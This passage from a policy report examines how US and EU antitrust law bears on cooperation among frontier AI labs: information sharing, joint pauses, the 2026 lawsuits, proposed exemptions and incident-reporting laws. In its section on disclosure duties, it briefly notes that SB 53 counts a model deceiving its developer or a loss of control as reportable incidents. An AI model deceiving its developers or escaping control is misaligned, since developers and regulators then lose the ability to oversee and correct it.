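A careful critic would also save a dated copy of the rival's documents, since companies sometimes change them without notice, and would ask the rival for an explanation before publishing. A critic who checks the facts first and promptly corrects mistakes is hard to accuse of malice.

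### Exchanging information

A company that acts alone in criticising a rival has made no agreement with a competitor, so the main antitrust prohibition doesn't apply. It can apply if several companies first discuss what to do. Two companies could probably compare test results to check whether an accusation is true. If they also agreed to deny customers or computing power to the rival, they would be organising a boycott.

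Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans could help companies coordinate even without a formal agreement. This complicates the proposal, popular with the experts in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, that companies notify each other before a release. An independent evaluator could reduce the problem by passing on the dangerous finding but not the launch date.

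Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) signalled that they were still focusing on companies that share competitively sensitive information.

Congress removed much of the antitrust doubt for cybersecurity in 2015 by exempting the exchange of information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights, but not a discovery that a model can help design a biological weapon. A House AI bill would extend the 2015 law through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call.

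Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would survive a legal challenge, but companies may not risk one. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. That is plausible, but each company also had trade secrets to protect. Companies that don't want to cooperate could also use antitrust law as an excuse.

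### Agreeing to hold back

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, or automatically. Companies that make such an agreement can't defend it by proving that they meant well or that it did some good.

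A joint pause looks like a limit on output because competitors promise each other to stop developing or selling products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this problem in response to an essay from Anthropic, which expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed four versions in 2023, and Felstead's earlier paper assesses each:

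| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise to notify each other and pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | High; possibly illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint limit |
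| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders developers to pause | None under section 1 |

Companies need clear promises, notice, verification and penalties to be confident that their rivals have paused. As Felstead points out, these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what it said.

Safety might not be an accepted defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not allow an industry to argue that competition itself is bad.

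A court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. Judges also hesitate to apply the *per se* rule to arrangements they have little experience with. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

A shared testing standard is legally much safer than an agreement to pause. Suppose several companies agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each then decides for itself what to release. Customers can compare the models more easily, and no company has promised to sell less. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, which Congress has guaranteed for many joint research projects and for standards bodies. If the companies also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, the standard would start to resemble a pause.

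Companies can also abuse safety standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court later ruled that the steel pipe makers could be sued under antitrust law. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face similar suspicion if it adopted tests that only its founders could afford.

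Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit production or "technical development". Companies can defend even a serious restriction, unlike an agreement that is illegal *per se* in America. They must show that the restriction brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

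The European Commission has punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement between AI companies to limit their safeguards would be at least as hard to justify, though a minimum standard that each was free to exceed would be easier to defend. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top antitrust official is unconvinced that less competition would make AI safer.

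### Subscribers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

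The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements and have no leaked emails, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. As evidence of intent, they cite Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

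On the public facts, the case looks fairly weak. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to allege an illegal agreement, and praising a competitor's essay falls well short of promising to follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI later announced different delays for different reasons, while Google kept releasing models quickly. But OpenAI had confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about that work.

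Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. Developers worried about a rival's release are therefore freer to ask officials for a rule than to enforce one themselves.

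### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the legal risk without giving AI companies a general exemption.

Government agencies could publish guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to address AI safety. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, wants any new guidelines to contain no safe harbours, which are categories of cooperation that the agencies promise not to challenge (*AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*).

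The old safe harbours would not have helped much anyway. One covered collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered research if at least three independent efforts could replace it. A pause by every frontier developer would fail both tests. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

Companies could instead use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask whether it currently intends to sue over a planned collaboration. The department may approve, object or decline to say, and it can change its position later. A company might hesitate to ask because an unclear answer could leave it worse off.

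A third option is for Congress to create an exemption. An existing law requires courts to judge many joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple it, but it excludes agreements that restrict sales. Felstead would amend the law to permit pauses that respond to specific dangers, last a limited time and remain open to review.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill that would give companies a defence in court if they had cooperated in good faith on certain AI security risks (Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill covers limited delays as well as information sharing, if the companies notify the Justice Department in writing. Schnabel and Crane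 (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, though Schnabel leads the Law Reform Institute, which had drafted a similar exemption. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argued that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to Schiff's office.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These objections are stronger against a broad exemption than against a bill that requires notice and lets courts stop abuses.

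The government could also organise the restraint. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain capability, the companies would be obeying it rather than conspiring. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the president can invite companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence, with some protection from antitrust suits. Informal encouragement from the White House offers no such protection, so the president's approval would not make a private promise to slow down lawful. The Accord is probably safe, however, because it sets no limit on speed.

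None of these solutions appears to have been adopted by early December 2026. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the experts itself, so their answers are not a survey of the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already cooperate more than the argument over a waiver suggests.

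### Duties that could replace a rival's flag

Competitors would have less need to expose each other if every developer had to disclose its own problems. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all move in this direction. The Code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
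|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Code published July 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
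| Protection for staff who report | Special protection for staff who manage serious risks | General state labour law | EU whistleblower law |

Regulators receive far more information than the public does. Under the EU Code, developers send detailed safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but outsiders may see only a summary. California will publish incident information in anonymous form. These reports may lead a regulator to act, but a competitor often couldn't use them to check whether its rival had behaved responsibly.

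A report may also come too late or not at all. Under SB 53, stolen weights or a loss of control generally count as a critical incident only if someone is hurt, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count without any injury. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would count theft and loss of control even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

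None of the three regimes requires a company to report a competitor's failures. But under the AI Act, a business that builds its product on another company's model can file a formal complaint about that company. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A competitor with good evidence could take it to one of the panel's experts instead of the press.

SB 53 also gives legal force to the largest developers' own safety frameworks. If they make an important change to a framework, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. California's attorney general can seek penalties, so a competitor that notices a breach could report it to that office. xAI's breach of its own dishonesty limit in August 2025 predates this law.

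### When candour becomes evidence

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

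As private plaintiffs under that law, the nonprofits must have lost money or property, although an organisation can sometimes count resources it spent responding to the practice. They must also persuade a judge to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. But courts usually let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and an executive who has called a technology dangerous would struggle to claim that nobody saw the danger.

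The subscribers in one lawsuit object to companies that agreed to slow down, while the nonprofits in the other object to companies that keep going. Both groups cite statements in which executives were unusually open about risk.

Public flags create the same legal exposure. If OpenAI called a rival reckless for launching without a certain test, anyone harmed by an OpenAI model that had skipped the test could quote the accusation in court. A private warning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a court can order companies to hand over their emails. Silence has risks too, particularly for a publicly traded company, whose shareholders may sue if it misleads them about a serious danger.

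American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. One purpose of this rule is to avoid discouraging repairs. No similar rule protects a company that warns the public about its own industry.
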